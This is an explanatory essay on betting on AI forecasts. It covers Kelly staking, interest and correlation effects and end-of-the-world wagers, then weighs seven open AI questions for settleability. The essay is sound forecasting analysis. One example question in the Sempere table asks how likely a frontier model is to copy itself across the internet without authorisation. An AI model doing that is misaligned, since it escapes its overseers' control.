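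*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) makes the same point about markets in general. It treats prices as probabilities discounted for delay, locked-up money and the risk that the platform fails or settles a question wrongly. On this account, the discount makes contracts on near-certain outcomes look too cheap, and allowing for it removes some of the apparent error. An earlier study by Page and Clemen covered more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), they found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the event but significantly biased further from it.

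Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and positions to customers in the United States whose average monthly balance is at least $250, though the rate can change at any time. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026 there were 13 of these, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so bets on AI earned no interest there.

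The next table gives the confidence needed to justify buying "no" at 90 cents when safe interest is 4%. It ignores fees and assumes the price stays near 90 cents, which matters because Kalshi calculates interest on a position's current value.

| Time until the contract settles | No interest on the position | 3.5% interest on the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| 2 years | 97.3% | 90.9% |
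| 3 years | Impossible | 91.5% |
| 5 years | Impossible | 92.6% |

An impatient bettor can sell before the contract settles if somebody wants to buy. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by its founder, Ed Kaim, illustrates how much liquidity varies between contracts. Polymarket's contract on J. D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election earns interest, and it took roughly $600,000 to move its price by a tenth of a point. The contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl earns none, and $30,000 would have bought every "no" contract on offer.

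Kaim blames the missing interest payments, although a presidential election would attract more traders anyway. He thought Polymarket's price for the Seahawks, 10.5 cents, was about 2 cents too high, judging by Kalshi's. To correct it, a trader would have had to pay 89.5 cents for "no" and wait nine months. At the 4.4% rate Kaim used, the trader would have lost nearly 3 cents of interest, more than the expected gain of about 2 cents.

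In a thin market, a bettor's own purchases also move the price against her. Suppose sellers offer 200 contracts at 42 cents, 300 at 46 and 500 at 50. Someone who buys all 1,000 pays an average of 47.2 cents, although the exchange displayed 42. The bettor with a probability of 47.5% should buy the first 200 at most, because the contracts at 46 cents are inside her no-trade band.

Finally, a bettor needs a larger advantage if the opponent might not pay. Cash App's *Disclosure* (2026) says that Kalshi keeps customers' trading money in separate accounts at its clearing house, which helps protect the money if the company gets into trouble. A private bet usually has no such protection. If a bettor with a 60% chance of winning stakes $100 at even odds, she expects to make $20. If there is a 10% chance that a losing opponent won't pay, she expects only $14, because she still has to pay whenever she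 loses. Zvi Mowshowitz says that bets with people who may not pay need a huge edge and are best left to professionals.

### Ten bets that are nearly one

A bettor who believes AI will advance faster than the market expects might buy ten contracts on outcomes such as benchmark records, revenue and time horizons. Each contract costs 40 cents, and she thinks each has a 55% chance of paying out. If she stakes 10% of her funds on each, she has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of losing everything if the outcomes are independent, but a 45% chance if one common cause decides all ten.

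In that extreme case, the ten contracts are a single bet. The Kelly stake of 25% has to cover all of them, which leaves 2.5% each.

Real AI bets fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. If every pair of n equal bets has a correlation of ρ, the bets spread risk about as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten bets are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent bets if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

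Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the correlation between AI contracts, but forecasters' past errors suggest it is high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants underestimated all four AI results, so anyone who bet with the superforecasters each time would have lost four times for much the same reason. In the 2025 survey, however, cybersecurity scores and revenue came out well above the median forecasts while programming scores came out below, so a bettor who covered several areas would have had some protection.

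Since the correlation is so uncertain, planning for whole scenarios is safer. The bettor can imagine a year in which a technical obstacle or a long pause in training delays everything, add up what she would lose on every contract, and reduce her stakes until she could bear the total. The total should include losses outside her bets. An engineer who owns shares in the AI company she works for already does badly in a slow year. For her, a bet on slow progress works as insurance and might be worth making even at a slightly unfavourable price.

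Because the bets share a cause, a bettor who wins eight of them in one year shouldn't count them as eight independent successes when deciding how much to trust her own forecasts over the market's. If she does, she will stake too much the next year.

### When the outcome changes what money is worth

The formulas above treat a dollar won as equal to a dollar lost, which is wrong when the event itself changes the value of money. In 2018 Mowshowitz wrote about a market where people bet Ether, a cryptocurrency, on whether Ether would end the year above $500. Suppose the chance is 50%, and one Ether will be worth $700 if the answer is "yes" and $350 if it is "no". A contract that pays one Ether for "yes" then has a fair price of two-thirds of an Ether, because each Ether is worth twice as much if the answer is "yes". Someone who read the price as a probability would overestimate the chance by 17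 percentage points.

The economic growth bet from August 2026 has the opposite problem. If growth does explode, William MacAskill and his partners, who bet on it, will probably be much richer already, so their winnings will matter less to them. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the odds as 4 to 1, which imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. Alex Tabarrok adds that he would side with Benjamin Moll, who bet against it.

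Suppose an extra dollar would be worth half as much to everyone in a world with explosive growth. The bet is then worth taking for the fast-growth side only if explosive growth has more than a 33% chance, and for Moll's side at any chance below that. Two people who each put the chance at 25% would both prefer Moll's side. The 20% figure is the probability implied by the stakes, and may be well below what MacAskill's side believes.

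The time until a bet settles also matters. If Moll's side had to lock up its $240,000 until early 2034, winning $60,000 would earn it about 3% a year, less than it would get from safe interest at 4%. Bettors who only promise to pay don't lose that interest, but they have to trust each other for more than seven years.

In the extreme case, a bet on catastrophe, the doubter has to pay first. Caplan (2017) describes such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface.

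Under these terms, Yudkowsky gets to spend $100 even if he is right. If Caplan is right, he doubles his money, which equals a return of 5.5% a year above inflation for 13 years. Caplan wrote that he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner said that without the public debate this was just a loan. The arithmetic supports this. If safe savings earn 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to $129 over the 13 years, so Caplan expects to gain if he thinks the chance of getting his $200 is above 65%. People who put the chance of the world ending at 1%, 10% or 30% would all have taken Caplan's side if they were sure that Yudkowsky would pay.

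A smaller repayment could distinguish those people in theory, but hardly in practice. A lender who saw a 1% chance of human extinction would need to get back $131, and one who saw a 10% chance would need $144. If safe savings earned 3% instead of 2%, the first lender would need $148. A one-point rise in the interest rate therefore changes the required repayment more than a rise in the chance of extinction from 1% to 10%.

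Default is another complication. A commenter on Caplan's post pointed out that Yudkowsky may be a less reliable borrower if he expects the world to end, since he would have less reason to save for 2030. But the bet isn't good evidence of his beliefs, because he said it did not necessarily represent a strong view. He explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he had jokingly tried to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

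In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. If Caplan wins, he earns at least 19% a year above inflation, because the wait is less than four years. He needs only about a 54% chance of repayment to come out ahead on this bet, so Colbourn's acceptance is stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's was, assuming Colbourn could have borrowed at a normal rate.

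Caplan also says he has never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't mean it. The argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of disaster, but little against someone who puts the chance at 20%, because that person still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the money.

Bettors can sometimes avoid the problem by settling the bet when an earlier sign of the event appears. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about explosive growth, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that one side could win as soon as the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before, when people would still be there to pay. He admitted that such conditions were rather arbitrary and that it was unsatisfying not to pay out until just before the end.

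### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle in an ordinary way. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% or less and gave Yudkowsky's forecast as 16% or more. He later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

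If Yudkowsky had bought a contract paying $1 from Christiano, both would have expected to profit at any price between 8 and 16 cents. The table shows the profit each could expect by his own estimate.

| Price of "yes" | Yudkowsky's expected profit | Christiano's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | 8 cents | 0 |
| 10 cents (odds of 9 to 1) | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| 12 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents |
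| 16 cents | 0 | 8 cents |

They staked their reputations rather than money. Other people could bet on the question with play money on the website Manifold. One commenter pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. He thought this was an excellent bet but complained that it would lock up his funds for years.

The terms left the deadline unclear. Christiano meant a system built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025. In his comments on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano tried to establish the earlier deadline. The difference could have decided the outcome if a system had first succeeded in autumn 2025. But AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved "yes".

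Yudkowsky won, but he had still thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold. He gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1 (92% to 84%).

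Kelly stakes produce the same ratios. Suppose each man had $1,000 and they traded at 12 cents. Yudkowsky would stake 4.5%, or $45, and Christiano would stake a third, or $333. After the gold medal, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano $667, which is 2 to 1. Without it, Christiano would have $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that whenever everyone bets the Kelly stake, each bettor's share of the money changes exactly as much as trust in that bettor should under Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating on evidence.

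Even favouring the winner's broader view of AI by 2 to 1 may be too much. Christiano noted that neither of them had thought about the question for long, and that a few hours' guesswork about a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whose view is right. Another commenter would have favoured the winner by only about 1.05 to 1.

Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by taking more risk. If he had given the gold medal a probability of 80%, the medal would have favoured him by 10 to 1, but a failure would have favoured Christiano by 4.6 to 1. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance for this reason. Christiano also wished they had found more disagreements to bet on. Ten independent results that each favoured the same person by 2 to 1 would together favour him by about 1,000 to 1, though the combined advantage would be far smaller if all ten depended on the speed of AI progress.

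The medal was stronger evidence about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano had written beforehand that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

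## Which AI questions open today pass these tests?

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere and several colleagues published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. They gave each question one to three stars for importance, and labeled the three-star questions by what someone could usefully do with them.

| Mark | Suggested use | Example |
|---|---|---|
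| FT | A forecasting tournament | How many calculations per second per dollar will Nvidia's most advanced chip offer in 2025? |
| FE | A rough estimate that multiplies a few guesses together | How much will the world spend on training AI in an average year from 2024 to 2040, as a multiple of 2023? |
| RP | A research project | What fraction of labour will AI automate by 2035? |
| DG | Collecting data | By what year will at least 15% of US patents be for designs generated mainly by AI? |
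| UF | A forecast by a small group, because the question may be impossible to settle | How likely is the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet? |

Many questions have two marks, and Sempere's group says the line between FT and UF is fairly arbitrary. Metaculus wants strict rules while Manifold accepts looser ones, so a question can suit Manifold but not Metaculus. The group also proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgement when no published source could settle a question.

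The marks mostly reflect whether a question can be settled, and are little help in judging whether anyone can forecast it. For example, the list recommends a tournament question on what share of economic output will go to salaries in 2100. A council could answer that in 2100, but nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. The stars are no guide to betting either. The question of what OpenAI or Anthropic will be worth by 2030 gets one star, although people later placed real bets on Anthropic's value.

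Sempere's essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* explains why many questions fail. Long-range forecasters get almost no feedback, and habits that work over months, such as expecting slow change, may mislead them over decades. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, would settle too late for the answer to be useful. Forecasters may also fail to consider what ends up happening, as Sempere says most observers did with the rise of large language models.

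He also warns that forecasters can build a good record by ignoring rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. After 49 years without one, someone who always said 0% has a total Brier score of zero, and someone who correctly said 2% has a total of 0.02. Lower scores are better, so the careless forecaster is slightly ahead until the catastrophe happens, and we can't tell from their scores before then which of them to trust.

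Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on forecasting AI, because he thinks the alternatives, such as relying on pundits, may be worse.

### A score on Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so that people can compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. A bet on the coming year could use this wording:

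> Will the highest ECI score that Epoch AI shows on its website on 1 December 2027 be at least 180?

In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, the 15 months from Astra's release to December 2027 would add 17.5 points, for a forecast of about 184 or 185. The slower pace from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024 would give 179, and the pace from GPT-5 to Astra would give about 187.

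If the typical error is four points, the chance of reaching 180 is about 87%, compared with 45% for 185 and 8% for 190. The four-point figure is a judgement based on how far apart the three trends are. A "yes" contract on 180 would be attractive at 70 cents but not at 85.

This question does well on the test of past record, because people have forecast benchmark scores better than other AI questions this far ahead. One unusual result should also distort an index of many tests less than it would a single benchmark. A forecaster needs to know the benchmarks and the pace of releases, but not inside information about any one company. As the deadline approaches, laboratories will know their own scores before anyone else does, so betting early is safer.

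Epoch AI's tables differ slightly between editions, with o1 scoring 142.3 in one and 142.7 in another, so the terms of a bet should specify whether a later correction counts. They should also specify what happens if Epoch AI changes the scale. Bettors should look up the current record before agreeing to a price, because the large laboratories released new flagship models in November.

This question is worth betting on if the price is wrong. It would no longer be worth betting on if a new scale were introduced without a way to convert old scores. A long industry-wide halt in training would make the trend a poor starting point, but the question would still be forecastable.

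### METR's longest time horizon

> What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have reported for any model by 31 December 2027?

METR's time-horizon measure has a clear trend, frequent results and forecasters who know it well. A question about the record horizon still fails the settlement test, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The record reached that limit in May 2026, when METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Above the limit, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by a large factor.

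A bettor might use the 80% horizon instead, which was only 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model's 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

These dates look late. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. A model would get there in September 2026 at METR's rate of one doubling every 89 days, and by the end of January 2027 at the slower long-run rate of one every 196 days. Both rates come from the 50% horizon, so they are only a rough guide to the 80% horizon, which would still have to grow far more slowly to take until 2030.

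METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same tasks. The Mythos preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well beyond what METR can measure. So even if models' 80% horizon soon passes eight hours, as forecast, bettors could still dispute the test result.

We would decline to bet on this question because of problems with settling it. It would be almost as good as the ECI question if there were a new set of longer tasks and the contract named one scoring rule.

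### The share of US firms using AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026, discuss the results. The share of businesses answering yes to the same survey question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

> In the first results that the Census Bureau publishes after 1 December 2027, will at least 30% of US businesses report using AI?

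Adding half a point a month for 16 months after August 2026 gives exactly 30%. If the share instead keeps growing by the same proportion, it reaches 33%. Because the trend is based on only two readings, small errors in them can change the forecast considerably. If each reading is off by up to half a point, the true rise could be anywhere from three to five points, and the straight-line forecast anywhere from 27.5% to 32.5%.

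Nobody has a scored record on this question. The nearest comparison is with other slow-moving quantities in the 2022 tournament, where simple rules matched or beat individual forecasters. That is a reason to forecast close to the trend and distrust arguments that adoption is about to take off. It also means that a price near 50 cents gives no reason to bet, while 20 or 80 cents would deserve a closer look.

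The question is attractive mainly because a bettor is unlikely to be betting against insiders. No company can decide the result, and only a few officials will see it early. A forecaster needs to understand surveys more than AI. The answer comes within about a year, so a bettor gives up little interest on the money staked.

A bet is worthwhile if the price is badly wrong, but the stake should be small until the series is longer. The decisive test is whether opponents are better informed. A change in the survey question would reverse this verdict, because people might answer the new version differently even if they used AI no more than before. The contract should quote the survey question in full and require refunds if the bureau rewrites it.

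### Anthropic's valuation at flotation

Polymarket's question *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has closed. Bettors had been trading on it since August, and Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. The table compares the odds on 4 November with those on 19 November, during the shares' first day of trading.

| Company's value | 4 November | 19 November |
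|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 1.5% | 8.65% |
| $1.25 to $1.5 trillion | 6.5% | 61.95% |
| $1.5 to $1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 25.7% |
| Above $1.75 trillion | About 25% | About 2% |

*Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026) reports the later odds and explains how much depended on how valuation was defined. Polymarket multiplied the closing share price by the number of shares outstanding. A "fully diluted" valuation also counts shares that employees may receive later. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion by Polymarket's method and $1.5 trillion fully diluted.

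Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17. At that price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the company at about $1.3 trillion on outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted. Polymarket's method therefore favours the $1.25 to $1.5 trillion bracket, which traders had priced at 6.5% two weeks earlier. A "yes" contract on that bracket cost 7.8 cents on 4 November and would have paid $1 if the bracket proved correct.

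News outlets also differed over the company's value. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) gave $1.3 trillion, while Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gave about $1.75 trillion. Under the market rules reproduced on explorer.struct.to, the figure comes from the exchange's official listing page, or from "another reliable source" if that page doesn't show it. A value on the boundary between two brackets goes to the higher one. Settling the market on Gulf News' figure would have paid out on a bracket two places too high.

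The early odds were probably wrong for other reasons besides a misread definition. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing later that month. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, they discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. So some of the change in the odds was a reasonable response to news.

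The tests would have helped with this bet but not made it easy. A careful bettor applying the settlement test would have checked the share count and so moved away from the favourite. The test about opponents would have given a reason for caution, since bankers could see how many shares investors had ordered. The market was also thin, with about $319,000 traded by 4 November and a gap of more than five cents between the buying and selling prices of the leading contract.

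Luck mattered too. According to a calculation in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site aktiencheck.de, the winning bracket covered closing prices from about $95 to $114. The shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed about $2 above the lower limit, so they traded near both ends of the bracket within a day.

Before the listing, bettors should have checked the share count or else made a forecast without betting on it. A contract based on fully diluted value would have had a different winner. Bettors may face the same issue again, because The Paypers reports that OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027.

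### A federal AI safety law

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* stood at 21% on 26 July, with 820 forecasters. A copy on Manifold stood at 26% in May. Under the main rule given there, the question resolves "yes" if a law or executive order made in 2026 imposes at least one new AI safety requirement on a private organisation that develops or deploys AI models. Required risk assessments, safety tests and incident reports would all count.

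Including executive orders makes a large difference, because an order needs only the president's signature. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued an order on AI innovation and security on 1 June. The question was still open in late July, and Metaculus listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast. The rules of a 2025 question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted only legislation, not executive orders, so the two forecasts are for different events.

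The July figure of 21% is out of date even if nothing has happened since, because less of the year remains. If the daily chance of a qualifying law or order were constant, a 21% chance over the 158 days from 26 July to the end of the year would fall to about 4% over the 27 days left on 4 December.

One reason for a higher probability is that members of Congress are trying to act before the session ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu wants it passed this month, but the bill was still in committee in late November. It gives the government 90 days after enactment to write the rules, so people could dispute whether it had imposed a requirement in 2026.

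A forecast of about 4% is useful to a company planning its January budget but leaves little to bet on. A "no" contract at 95 cents would have an expected profit of one cent before fees, so the question is worth forecasting but not betting on at that price. The forecast would change at once if a safety requirement entered a bill that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. If the "yes" price stayed at 15 or 20 cents without any such news, "no" would be worth considering once the bettor had checked for news they had missed.

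Whether a federal AI law passes next year probably depends on whether President Trump will sign it, and prediction markets have had some notable failures with personal decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they may get help from some Republicans, but that Trump resists rules that could slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have alone.

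Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 at 35% in August 2025. That was before the election, so the forecast is a weak guide now. Metaculus also based a second question on that forecast, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, which opened on 18 August and resolved "no" 11 days later. Sempere's essay describes forecasting other people's forecasts as a way to get around slow feedback. The second question gave 46 people a quick score, but for predicting other forecasters rather than Congress.

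### The first general AI system

Forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people across the board differ by two decades.

| Who forecast, and when | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey, around the start of that year | AI that is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
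| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Metaculus's two medians are about four years apart, though they were taken on the same day. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A very capable system could fail that definition because of one occupation or its running costs. The Institute's post is also inconsistent, since a footnote describes the standard as beating the top human performance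 on most such tasks.

The Institute's dates also leave out people's doubts that AGI will arrive at all. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. If the chance rises steadily between the dates the experts gave, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

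The choice of forecasters also matters. Sempere says his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more change from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did, although both groups included people with strong short-range records.

Accuracy on recent questions doesn't settle the disagreement, because respondents with early and late dates did about equally well in 2025. The AI Futures Project points out that the survey's respondents were about right on 2025 benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. Several of its own staff also did well, with Jonas Vollmer finishing 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th out of 413. Sempere calls choosing long-range forecasts by recent accuracy a "Faustian bargain", because skill over one year may not last over ten.

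Evidence about long-range forecasting in general is mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. He also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, far better than always saying 50%. The arrival of AGI is not a slow-moving variable with a long history, so the first finding seems the better guide.

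The spread in the table shows that informed people disagree, and that small changes in the question or the people asked move the median by years. It is therefore not a range that probably contains the true date, which could fall before 2028 or after 2050. Even if all five medians had been 2035, that would not have made 2035 reliable, because the forecasters could share the same mistake.

Suppose a contract on a general AI system by the end of 2032 costs 35 cents. That is too cheap if Metaculus is right to put the chance slightly above 50%, but too expensive if the Institute's experts are right to put it at 25% by 2039, even assuming AGI arrives this century. No track record shows which forecast is more accurate, and traders on either side would have to tie up their money for six years to find out.

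Betting on this date is not reasonable, because no one has a track record on this question. People who must plan around a date can still use the published medians, along with their definitions. A reasonable bet would instead be on an earlier sign that the bettors disagree about and can settle within a year or two.

### The Marcus and Brundage wager

In the ten-task bet set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Miles Brundage beats Gary Marcus if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by then, and a panel of judges decides. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game within hours. The expert ones are writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest four are:

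- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage needs eight successes to win, so the hardest tasks decide the bet. If AI manages the six easier tasks and the mathematical proofs, he has seven and still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery worthy of a major prize.

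Even a clairvoyant who could describe every book AI will write by the end of 2027 might not know whether the judges will think one deserves a Pulitzer. Requiring a real prize would help only a little, since committees may refuse AI entries and Nobel Prizes often come decades after the work. The outcome may therefore depend more on the judges' taste than on anything a forecaster of AI can study.

The wager does well on some other tests. It ends in about a year and has a stated threshold, and no laboratory is likely to know the result in advance. Two people with opposed views have also committed to the same list, which makes the wager a useful public record whoever wins.

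A side bet on the result is best declined because it is unclear what work the judges would pass. Publishing examples of work they would pass and fail would partly fix this. A bet on one of the more checkable tasks would be better. For the mathematical proofs, the bettors could draw 50 at random from journals published in 2027, give AI a week to translate each into a form that a proof-checking program can read, and count how many the program accepts. An expert would still have to confirm that each translation states the same theorem as the original.

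### The seven verdicts

| Question | Latest figure | Verdict | Deciding test | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record of at least 180 on 1 December 2027 | Record of 167, September 2026; trend implies 184 or 185 | Bet if the price is off | Past record | A new scale that can't be compared with the old one |
| METR's longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2027 | At least 16 hours, May 2026 | Decline | Settlement | Longer tasks and a named scoring rule |
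| At least 30% of US firms using AI in December 2027 | 22%, August 2026; trend implies 30% to 33% | Bet if the price is well off, with a small stake | Who is on the other side | A rewritten survey question |
| Anthropic's value at flotation | Closed at about $1.3 trillion on 19 November 2026 | Bet only after checking the share count | Settlement | A rule based on fully diluted value |
| US AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | 21% on 26 July; about 4% by 4 December if the daily chance stayed the same | Forecast but do not bet | Price | A safety requirement in a must-pass bill, or a "yes" price far above the forecast |
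| Date of the first general AI system | Medians from 2028 to 2050, depending on definition and forecasters | Decline | Past record | An earlier sign that bettors can settle within two years |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Private wager; eight successes needed | Decline | Settlement | Published examples of passes and failures |
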